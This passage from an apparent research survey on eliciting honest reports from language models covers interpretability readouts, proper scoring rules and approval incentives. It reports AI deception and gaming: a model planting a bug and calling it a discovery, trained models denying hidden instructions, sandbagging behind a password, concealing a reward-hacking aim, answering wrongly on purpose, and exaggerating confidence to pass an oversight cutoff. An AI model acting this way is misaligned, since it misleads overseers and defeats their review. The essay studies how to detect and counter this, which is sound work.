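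These experiments need good controls, because damaging almost any important part of a network makes its answers worse. When Yang and Yeung erased the part of a small model's activations that seemed to carry its answers, accuracy fell to about chance, but erasing a random part of the same size lowered it just as much. A specific change, such as turning one answer into another chosen in advance, is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

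The most detailed work of this kind comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to identify what a model is ready to talk about, whether or not it ever does. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, then averaged over a thousand prompts:

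J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and word t. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), then applying the model's own final step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of the words that this activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts, rather than what it happens to say in one.

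In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high on the list. When the researchers replaced the soccer component with one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They also split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part their method captures, typically 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the captured part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The model's reports therefore seem to depend on a small, identifiable part of its internal state.

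This doesn't make the reports honest. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, decided to plant one, and set out to present it as a discovery. The word "fake" ranked high in the readout while the model was writing the step that added the bug, before its text hinted at deception. In another experiment, researchers wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option 88% of the time. In both cases the model had a relevant thought available and didn't report it.

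The list does not show what the model believes either. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the list, although the model was only following an instruction. The list also gives separate words without showing how they fit together. If "Jupiter", "Saturn" and "wrong" all appeared while a user disputed which planet has the shortest day, the model might be rejecting either answer. This makes it hard to apply the standards of accuracy and coherence, which require whole claims.

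A model can also use information that never appears on the list. In one test, it correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared on the list only when the question was explicitly about time. So Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or deceptive thinking passes through the part they can read. Yang and Yeung's criterion is that a report should follow evidence and ignore pressure. They say a report can't do this unless the relevant content is available, but that having the content available doesn't ensure that the report will.

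### Choices and bets

Economists and philosophers can infer a person's beliefs from her choices. For example, they can offer her either a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if a spinner lands on red, and vary how much of the spinner is red. If she switches from the rain bet to the spinner once it is 70% red, her probability of rain is about 70%. She never has to state a probability, and her choices affect her chance of winning the dollar.

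Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar, and that nobody knows whether it would want one. Payments for accurate forecasts, which the next section covers, have the same problem. Their other objection, that models do little except produce text, has become outdated since 2024. The model that planted a bug was acting on software, and an agent's actions can serve as bets if success at the task depends on the facts. If a coding agent calls a function safe but carefully avoids using it, that is some evidence that it believes otherwise.

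Still, a choice reflects what an agent wants as well as what it believes. The coding agent might avoid the function because it is slow. True beliefs would help both a model that wants to inform its user and one that wants to deceive him, but the two would use them differently. Ren and colleagues found some sign of stable preferences when they asked models to choose between outcomes. Models that placed more value on honest acts in these choices tended to lie less. But the models only said what they would choose and never received the outcome, so these choices were reports too.

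### Showing that a model knows what it misreports

Wang and colleagues needed to show that their dishonest models knew the truth rather than being mistaken. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive, and they give separate evidence of knowledge for each of their five test settings. One setting is based on MASK. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are neutral and incorrectly when the user implies a harmful purpose, so the neutral answers are again the evidence that the model knows the truth.

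A third setting gives much better evidence. The researchers trained Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions hidden in a simple cipher, such as an instruction to write its answer as a series of live news updates. The model also obeyed hidden instructions it had never seen in training, so it must have been able to decode them. When a user asks what the hidden instruction is, however, the model denies knowing of one. An evaluator can conclude that this denial is false without trusting anything the model says about itself, because the model can't follow an instruction without registering its content.

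The evidence is weaker for a model that Wang and colleagues trained to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password it imitates a less capable model, and it might believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief apart from the context. Wang and colleagues showed the model its own solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. This worked quite well, with a score of 0.87. They also had the model write the user's next message. The simulated user prompted an admission of error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Such an admission is only about 1.9 times as likely after a wrong solution as after a correct one, so it is modest evidence that the model knew a particular answer was wrong.

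Across all five settings, training the models to be honest in unrelated conversations raised their average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. Neither method gave the models information about the test questions, so the improved answers must have come from knowledge the models already had.

### When the neutral answer is also false

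Most of these comparisons treat a neutral answer as the belief, but a neutral answer is itself a report. Suppose a model distorts every report by the same amount c, measured in log-odds, and pressure z adds a further shift p(z), which is zero in the neutral case:

logit R(b, z) = logit b + c + p(z).

Subtracting the neutral report from the pressured one cancels c and leaves p(z). If a model believes a claim at 80% and c is −2.77, it will report 20% in every neutral conversation. If pressure has no further effect, the model will also report 20% under pressure, so the comparison will show no problem and MASK would classify the model as honest but inaccurate.

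The cipher model shows that this problem arises in practice. It denies the hidden instruction when asked an ordinary question, so an evaluator who took that denial as its belief would see no contradiction in a later denial. The mathematics model poses a similar problem, because an evaluator without the password would probably conclude that it was bad at mathematics.

The best reply narrows the claim to the effect of pressure. Yang and Yeung describe their neutral reference as the model's own report, not as an external source of truth. Comparing it with a pressured report measures how pressure changes what the model reports, which is what invariance concerns. This measurement is valid even if both reports are dishonest. The anchor condition separately requires the neutral report to match the model's belief.

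When the correct belief is known, an evaluator can judge with some confidence whether a model's neutral answers match its beliefs. Yang and Yeung's test gives the reliability of each piece of evidence, so the correct belief is known. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave the right neutral answer 98% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 0.11 on average. The model could still have been misreporting its beliefs throughout, but only if those beliefs were wrong and its distortions happened to correct them. An evaluator can then reason like an interpreter of an unknown language. Because the model's neutral answers match the facts wherever she can check them, she provisionally trusts them where she can't.

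This is a reasonable default for questions about planets or poverty rates. It is much less safe when the model has a reason to misreport even under neutral wording. For example, training may have rewarded a particular answer to "do you have hidden goals?", and removing pressure from the prompt wouldn't undo that training. A good record on geography is weak evidence of honesty on such a question.

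To avoid this circularity, an evaluator needs evidence that isn't another answer to the same question. The clearest example is a task that the model can't do without the information, as with the cipher. Interventions can also help if they identify a state that guides the model's actions. If editing that state changes how the model plans and calculates, but its neutral report still contradicts what the state represents, the report probably doesn't match the model's belief.

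Researchers can also test their methods on models with deliberately planted secrets. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a version without the hidden aim. This is encouraging, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. Planted lies may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Wang and colleagues note that they trained their models to lie but not to defend the lies consistently in other contexts.

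A model that defended a lie in everything it did would be harder to expose and harder to describe as lying. Suppose it says that Saturn has the shortest day, calculates and plans as if this were true, and has no internal state that both represents Jupiter as the answer and affects anything it does. There would then be little reason to say that it secretly believes the answer is Jupiter. If it behaved this way only when it might be observed, it would have to store the real answer to act on it later, and an intervention would need to find that stored answer.

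## Proper scoring rules: payments that make the honest report the best one

A choice between two bets shows only whether a person's probability lies above or below some level. It is quicker to ask her for the probability itself and pay her by a formula that depends on her answer and the outcome. Statisticians call such a formula a scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a weather service pays its forecaster, in dollars, the probability she gave to whatever happened, so a 70% forecast of rain earns her $0.70 if it rains and $0.30 if it stays dry. If she believes rain is 70% likely, she expects to earn 0.7 × $0.70 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.58 by reporting 70%, but $0.70 by reporting 100%.

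### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let S(r, x) be the score for reporting the probability r. A forecaster who believes p expects

E(r; p) = p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if

E(p; p) ≥ E(r; p) for every belief p and every report r,

and strictly proper if E(p; p) is larger than E(r; p) whenever r differs from p. This is the economists' condition for incentive-compatibility, with the forecaster's belief as her private information. A flat fee is proper, but only a strictly proper rule gives her a reason to be honest. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, study a manager who buys forecasts from an analyst, and prove that the manager can limit herself to proper rules without losing any profit.

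The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, it is S(r, x) = −(r − x)². The forecaster expects

E(r; p) = −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is. If she believes 70% and reports 0.7, she expects −0.21. If she reports 0.9, she expects −0.04 − 0.21 = −0.25. Exaggerating gains her 0.08 if it rains and loses her 0.32 if it doesn't, and a 70% chance of rain isn't high enough to make up for the larger loss.

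The logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r increases is

(p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score peaks at r = p. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 0.7 and −0.76 from reporting 0.9. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who says "100%" and turns out to be wrong scores minus infinity, compared with −1 under the Brier rule.

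### Why convexity makes lying costly

Both rules follow a general recipe, which Savage described in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery extended in 2007. The recipe is easiest to see on a graph with the forecaster's belief p on the horizontal axis and her expected score on the vertical axis. Each report gives her two possible scores, one for each outcome, so her expected score from that report is a straight line in p, and choosing a report means choosing one of these lines.

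Let G(p) = E(p; p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster. Under a proper rule, the line for report r touches the curve G at p = r and never rises above it. A curve that lies on or above all of its tangent lines is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. This also works in reverse. Take any smooth convex function G and define the score by its tangents:

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r).

The resulting rule is proper, and strictly proper if G has no straight segments. Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic score.

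A forecaster who believes p and reports r has chosen the tangent at the wrong point. At her actual belief, that tangent lies below the curve, and the gap is what she expects to lose:

loss = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

Lying lowers the expected payment only because the curve bends away from its tangent between r and p. If the curve were straight there, the tangent would run along it, and lying would earn the same expected payment as honesty.

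Convexity also gives the forecaster a reason to learn more. Suppose her probability is 50% and research would move it to either 10% or 90%. Under the Brier score, she expects −0.25 if she reports now and −0.09 if she does the research first. The gain of 0.16 may not be worth the work. Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the rule proper but raises the gain to 16, so properness alone doesn't determine how much to pay. The manager described by Chen and colleagues has this problem, because she doesn't know how burdensome the analyst finds each level of effort and has to learn it from repeated dealings.

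### How much a lie costs

For a small lie, the loss is approximately

½ G″(p)(r − p)²,

where G″ is the curvature of G. Because the size of the lie is squared, halving a lie cuts its cost to a quarter, and very small lies are almost free under any smooth proper rule.

Scoring rules differ in where their curves bend. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so reporting 90% when the belief is 99% lowers the expected score by 0.0081, the same as reporting 50% when the belief is 59%. The logarithmic curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1, so the first misreport lowers the expected score by about 0.071 and the second by about 0.016. A developer who mainly cares about the difference between "almost certain" and "very likely" therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule, if she can accept its unlimited penalties.

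Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, works out this margin for an AI system that reports how well informed it is compared with a public baseline. A supervisor turns the report into a forecast and scores it with a proper rule from a family that has an adjustable power. Honesty is then strictly best for every level of information, which Lovén notes is a classical result. If the system's true level is M and it claims M′, it loses a fraction of its expected score equal to about

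½ (power − 1) × V × (M′ − M)²,

where V is a variance that measures how much the forecast changes as the level changes. If slightly better-informed systems make nearly the same forecasts, V is small, and a system can overstate its knowledge at almost no cost.

Lovén also uses a geometrical model of misreporting to look for a margin that holds for lies of every size. In that model, the effects that could destabilise an honest report are at most 73% as strong as the curvature that stabilises it when the outcome has two, three or four dimensions. This bound fails for some powers in five dimensions, and it failed for every power Lovén tried in six or seven. Honesty is still the best report in all of these cases, but without the guaranteed margin. The 73% figure is not fully proved, because it rests partly on numerical computation.

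### What other payments elicit

Changing the payment can change which kind of answer is optimal. The agent from the earlier example thinks a parcel has a 40% chance of arriving in one day, 25% in two and 35% in six.

| Payment | Best report | What it elicits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exact day, otherwise 0 | One day | The most probable value |
| Minus the error in days | Two days | The median |
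| Minus the squared error | Three days | The mean |
| Brier score for "arrives within one day" | 40% | The probability of that event |

Properness also applies to reports of things other than probabilities, such as the mean of a belief. Statisticians call a property of a belief elicitable if some payment makes reporting it the uniquely best choice. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) defines a rule as proper for the mean if no report has a higher expected score than the mean of the agent's belief.

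Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode, or most probable value, is not elicitable. This doesn't contradict the first row of the table, because his result concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. Any exact temperature has a probability of zero, so a payment for an exact hit would never reward anyone. Paying for a guess within half a degree elicits the midpoint of the most probable one-degree interval, which may differ from the peak of the distribution. When the list of possible answers is finite, right-or-wrong scoring gives each answer an expected payment equal to its probability, so the most probable answer is best, and it is uniquely best unless there is a tie. The best-guess anchor that Friedl and colleagues chose is therefore elicitable for multiple-choice questions.

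Right-or-wrong scoring gives the agent no reason to report how sure it is. If "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

A penalty for wrong answers fixes part of this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an agent that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

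One such quiz shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below the threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the payments from many quizzes with different thresholds gives a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. If each quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), an agent that states confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² when it is right and −c² when it is wrong. This equals one point for a correct answer plus the Brier score (written here as the negative squared error).

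### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Someone must eventually observe the outcome for a report to be scored. A later section covers other methods of paying for honesty when nobody can check the answer. The report must also affect the forecaster only through her score. A bank's forecast of its own failure, for example, could help cause that failure.

The forecaster must also maximise her expected score, which means being indifferent to risk if the score is money. A risk-averse forecaster paid by the Brier rule will report a probability closer to 50% than the one she believes, because this brings her two possible payments closer together. Economists avoid this problem by offering a fixed prize and using the score to set the probability of winning it. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

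Even this method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whichever way the event turns out. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows what happens otherwise:

reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if the event happens) / (value of the prize if it doesn't).

Suppose a party supporter thinks her party has an even chance of winning an election, and the prize would be worth 1.5 times as much to her if the party won, because she would spend it on celebrating. Her best report is then 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the prize is worth the same to her whether the party wins or loses, her best report is 50%, no matter how much she wants a victory.

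Choices between ordinary bets can't separate a belief from this kind of preference, because a higher probability and a more valuable prize affect her choices in the same way. Tsakas proposes a test that detects the distortion without measuring it. The experimenter finds an action that makes the event slightly more likely, such as a donation to the party's campaign, and offers the supporter a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the second gives her just one of the two. The chance of a donation is one half in both, so her choice doesn't change the party's chance of winning. If she prefers the first toss, the prize must be worth more to her when her party wins, and her earlier report was too high. The test works only if she cares about the donation solely for its effect on the result.

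### When people know the incentives

A rule can satisfy all these conditions in theory and still fail to get honest reports from real people. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the Brier rule with payment in chances of winning a prize, a version many economists regarded as the best rule available. In each of ten rounds, students learned the probability that a computer would select a red urn over a blue one, such as three in ten, and then had to report it. Because the experimenters had supplied the probability, they knew what an honest report would be.

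Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants, who all heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances. In that group 41.5% of the reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that never saw the numbers. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The informed group tended to err towards 50%.

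One reason is that lying lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly, while the protection it gives against a bad draw is easy to see. When the red urn has an 80% chance, a student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% lowers her overall chance only to 83% but raises her chance if the urn is blue to 51%. Reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance whichever urn it is, as several participants mentioned in their comments.

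Danz and colleagues also gave some participants a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. This lowered the rate of false reports for probabilities other than 50% to 39.8%, still about twice the rate among students who had not seen the numbers. Poor arithmetic therefore explains only some of the effect. In a short exercise at the end of an unrelated study, 162 other people chose directly among the pairs of chances. Nobody asked them about beliefs or told them how to get the best chance of winning, and most didn't pick the best pair.

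Danz and colleagues propose that a rule should be incentive-compatible in behaviour as well as in theory. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payments should choose the theoretically best one. The rule they tested failed both conditions. They suggest that cruder methods may work better, such as paying people only if they correctly name the most likely outcome. This elicits less information but gives a much stronger incentive. Someone who believes that one of two outcomes is 70% likely would, by her own estimate, reduce her chance of payment from 70% to 30% by naming the other.

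### What log loss on text elicits

Most of a language model's training uses a strictly proper scoring rule. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. Machine-learning researchers call the negative of this score log loss.

This rule scores predictions of which word appears next, so it elicits the distribution of the text. Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the phrase "the planet with the shortest day is" continue with "Jupiter" and 30% with "Saturn". A model that can't tell these documents apart does best by giving Jupiter 70%, even if its internal state represents Jupiter as 98% likely to be the right answer. The 70% is an accurate forecast of what people write, and it would be a mistake to read it as the model's confidence that Jupiter is the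 right answer.

The same mismatch appears when developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Wu and Hartline point out that log loss scores "I don't know" worse than incorrect answers, because the phrase is rare in the data. They instead score the text's meaning. A language model extracts the main points from a set of reference answers and records whether a new answer agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each one. A proper scoring rule then scores those judgements, treating silence or "I don't know" as a report of how often the point is true in general. In a test on students' peer reviews of homework, these scores matched the instructors' grades better than scores based on the students' numerical ratings did. The method assumes that a reviewer either knows a point or knows nothing about it, so it doesn't capture partial confidence, such as "probably".

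### Training a model to state its confidence

Many developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This elicits the best guess and puts no pressure on the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer and reward it with

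correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that gave its best answer and honestly stated 70% confidence would score −0.21 on average, but it could score a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the correctness term, an honest report scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is highest for the most probable answer, so the model has a reason to give its best answer and state its confidence honestly.

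The logarithmic score does not have this property. If the reward is one point for correctness plus the logarithmic score, a deliberate error with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues show that correctness plus a proper rule rewards the best answer if a correct answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. The Brier term meets this condition at any weight up to 1, but the logarithmic term fails at every weight. In their experiments, models trained on rewards that violated the condition sometimes learned to answer certain questions wrongly on purpose.

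Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes left out paragraphs it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error, same task | Calibration error, six other datasets |
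|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. But a model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If this model had said "62%" after every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero and its average squared error about 0.24. Its actual squared error was 0.21, only slightly better. The model did learn to make the distinction to some extent, since a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. A separate network trained to predict whether the latter model's answers were correct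 did almost as well on calibration, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an average squared error of 0.24.

Models that choose from a fixed list of options can get a similar incentive without stating a number. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) includes a proof that, on average, this reward moves the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In *SanSi* (2026), training of this kind gave a lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training in all three repetitions, for example 0.071 against 0.100, with about the same accuracy. The gains were modest, and the models given supervised training were already fairly well calibrated.

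A model in training doesn't study a table of payments, so it won't necessarily hedge as Danz and colleagues' students did. But the shape of the rule still seems to matter. Tan and colleagues compared several strictly proper rewards, including one that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while reporting 50% lowers it by about 0.05. An ideal learner would report 70% under any of these rewards. In practice, models trained on rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to be less confident.

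When a person answers under a proper scoring rule, she calculates her expected score from her own belief, so her best report is the one that matches it. When a developer trains a model, the average score depends on how often the answers are actually right. Suppose a model's internal state is 95% sure of a group of answers, of which 70% are correct. Training rewards it for saying "70%", whereas a person with the same belief would do best to say "95%". The model may learn to be less sure, which makes its report accurate and honest, or it may get the same score by staying 95% sure and learning to say "70%", which makes its report accurate but different from its belief.

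## When a report earns more than its score

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if she gains nothing from her report besides the score. But people usually ask for forecasts because they plan to act on them, and the forecaster may care what they do. A coding agent that reports 90% confidence in a change may get permission to make it without review. A forecast can also change the event it predicts.

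### A bonus that rises with the report

Suppose an agent receives the Brier score plus a bonus of 0.2r for reporting the probability r. If it believes p, it expects

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + 0.2r,

which is highest at r = p + 0.1. Its best report for a belief of 60% is therefore 70%. The exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.01 and raises its bonus by 0.02.

Some exaggeration pays under any smooth rising bonus, because the bonus grows roughly in proportion to a small lie and the cost only with its square. For a bonus h(r) and a scoring rule with curve G, the best report satisfies

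r − p = h′(r) / G″(r)

as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. A steeper bonus increases the distortion and a more sharply curved rule reduces it. The Brier curvature is 2 everywhere, so every report moves by 0.2/2 = 0.1. Under the logarithmic score, the same bonus moves a belief of 60% to about 64.6%, but a belief of 95% only to about 95.8%.

### A cutoff that allows for exaggeration

Approval is often a yes-or-no decision. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an overseer who approves an agent's proposed action if the agent reports a high enough chance of success. The agent receives a proper score for its report and also values approval.

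Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, and the overseer approves every report of at least 80%. An agent that believes 60% can report that honestly and go without approval, or claim 80% and get it. Claiming 80% worsens its expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, which equals the value of approval, so the agent is indifferent. If its belief is between 60% and 80%, the penalty is smaller than 0.04 and the agent gains by lying. If its belief is below 60%, the penalty is larger and the agent does better by being honest.

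| Agent's belief | Best report | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | The belief itself | Refuse |
| From 60% to 80% | 80% | Approve |
| Above 80% | The belief itself | Approve |

This cutoff works if the overseer wants to approve exactly those actions with at least a 60% chance of success. A 60% cutoff would work much worse, because every agent with a belief above 40% would then get approval.

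Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the method works for every strictly proper score. Let m be the break-even probability, at which the overseer doesn't mind whether she approves. She places the cutoff r₀ above m so that

G(m) − G(r₀) − G′(r₀)(m − r₀) = value of approval.

The left side is what an agent with belief m expects to lose by reporting r₀. With the same break-even point and prize, the logarithmic score gives a cutoff of about 73%. The overseer doesn't need to know how common each level of belief is.

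She does need to know how much the agent values approval relative to its score. If approval is really worth 0.09, agents that put the chance of success as low as 50% will claim 80% and be approved. For a trained model, this value depends on its training, and she may have no good way to measure it. She must also score refused proposals, which requires finding out whether they would have succeeded.

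The prize for approval can also be too large for any cutoff to work. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes 60% loses only 0.16 in expected score by reporting 100%. If approval is worth 0.25, agents that believe 50% will also report 100%, and the overseer can't distinguish them from agents that believe 60%. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only reports of 100%, and only 64% of the time. This lowers the expected prize to 0.16 and restores the boundary at 60%, but the overseer then rejects over a third of the proposals she wants. The logarithmic score avoids the problem because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited.

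The cutoff doesn't have to be abrupt. In the original example, the chance of approval could rise linearly from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80%, and the overseer would still approve the same agents. The overseer can't sort them perfectly with a gentler slope, but a slightly gentler one does little harm because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

The distorted reports are harmless to an overseer who only wants a yes or no, but they may mislead anyone else who reads them. Every agent whose belief is between 60% and 80% reports 80%, so if beliefs in that range are equally common, actions reported at 80% will succeed about 70% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician also reads. She can't tell from the score which belief in that range the agent held.

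Yang and Yeung's criterion rules out an agent that says 65% when nothing depends on the answer and 80% when approval does. Yet an honest agent would do worse under this cutoff. If it believed 65% and said so, it would fall below the cutoff, even though the overseer would like to approve it. If her agents became honest, she would have to lower the cutoff to 60%, and if only some were honest, no single cutoff would be right for both groups.

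### Which approval rules defeat honesty?

Lovén and Tarkoma say honesty fails when the approval rule is not affine, meaning that the chance of approval is not a straight-line function of the report. A companion paper by Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, proves that adding any smooth, non-constant payoff to a strictly proper score makes it no longer strictly proper. The bonus of 0.2r is affine, yet it moved the best report from 60% to 70%, so the broader statement is correct if honesty means reporting one's exact belief. Lovén and Tarkoma's own proof requires only that the extra payoff have some slope at the honest report.

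They treat affine rules as less harmful because the reader can correct the report. Under the Brier score, an affine bonus shifts every report by the same amount, so subtracting one constant recovers the belief. This works only if the reader knows the score and the size of the bonus, and the report has not reached 0 or 100%. With the bonus of 0.2r, every agent whose belief is 90% or more reports 100%, so the reader cannot tell their beliefs apart. Other scores and some curved bonuses also permit a correction, but it varies with the report.

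So the disagreement depends on whether someone corrects the report before using it. Chatbot users generally don't, so only a constant approval rule is safe for them. But a constant rule ignores the report, so it is useless for deciding what to approve.

An affine rule isn't much better at separating the agents the overseer wants to approve from those she wants to refuse. Suppose the chance of approval equals the report and approval is worth 0.04. Every report then rises by two percentage points, so an agent that believes 59% gets approval 61% of the time and one that believes 61% gets it 63% of the time, though the overseer wants to refuse the first and approve the second. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever a perfect cutoff exists, her best rule is never affine, and that best rule gives agents a reason to misreport.

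### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues add a choice of action to this setting. The agent picks an action, reports its chance of success and acts without human review if the report clears the bar. The trilemma concerns three goals: always choosing the most valuable action (helpfulness), always reporting its exact chance of success (calibration) and always getting approval (autonomy). No agent can meet all three if some of the most valuable actions have a chance of success below the bar.

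For example, suppose a plan is approved only if the reported chance of success is at least 80%. A coding agent can either rewrite a program, with a 60% chance of success, or make a less valuable patch, with a 95% chance. It can honestly report 60% for the rewrite and be turned down, claim 80% for the rewrite, or settle for the patch.

In the proof, the most valuable action has too low a chance of success, so the overseer refuses it when the agent reports honestly. The proof doesn't assume that the agent wants approval, so it applies equally to an agent that doesn't care about autonomy. This makes the trilemma less alarming than it sounds, since the bar is usually there to stop actions that are too likely to fail. The incentive problem is a separate result. Under the Brier score, an agent exaggerates whenever approval is worth more than the squared distance between its belief and the bar.

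The theorem also requires an exact report for each task. If half of an agent's tasks have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 95% chance, it can report 82.5% every time and always exceed the 80% threshold. Its reports would still be calibrated, like those of the forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning.

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding approval on Qwen-2.5-7B. The model answered each arithmetic, factual or coding task up to 32 times, and a program selected the answer with the highest combined payoff for accurate confidence and approval. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, because its stated confidence was almost always 100%. With 32 answers to choose from, raising the weight on approval from zero to four times the weight on accuracy increased the average squared error by 41%. On tasks where the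 model's chance of success was below a bar of 70%, about 66% of the selected answers had confidence within ten points above the bar, compared with 19% when the model gave only one answer.

Two other small models showed the same pattern. But the program selected answers using the payoff under study, so the experiment mainly shows that a model's ordinary output contains enough overconfident answers for the program to select. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether training on this payoff would teach a model to exaggerate.

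Their most practical remedy is to let one model choose the action and another, the critic, report its chance of success. If training rewards the critic only for accuracy, it gains nothing from getting the action approved. The critic needs as much information about the chance of success as the first model has, and its errors near the bar will let some bad actions through. Another remedy is to have the agent hand every task below the bar to someone more capable. This preserves the value of the work, but the agent could still gain by exaggerating its chance of success, so something other than its payoff must enforce the handover.

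### When nobody knows how much the expert cares

An overseer who knows the size of a bonus can cancel it. If a report earns an extra 0.2r, she can deduct 0.2r, leaving only the score. Boutilier (2012) worked out this kind of compensation for experts whose interest in a decision is known. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) considers an expert whose interest is private.

In Cowgill's example, a division manager forecasts demand for a product. Her company gains from expanding production if demand is high and loses if it is low. The manager also wants to expand regardless of demand, perhaps because it would increase her budget, and the company doesn't know how much this matters to her.

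Suppose the company expands with a probability equal to her forecast, r, and pays her the Brier score minus 0.2r, on the assumption that expansion is worth 0.2 to her. If it is really worth 0.3, she does best by forecasting five percentage points above what she believes, and if it is worth 0.1, five points below.

Cowgill proves that no other payment scheme can solve this by asking for the forecast alone. If every belief can come with at least two different stakes, such a scheme can make honesty optimal only if the action doesn't depend on the forecast. This holds however close the two stakes are.

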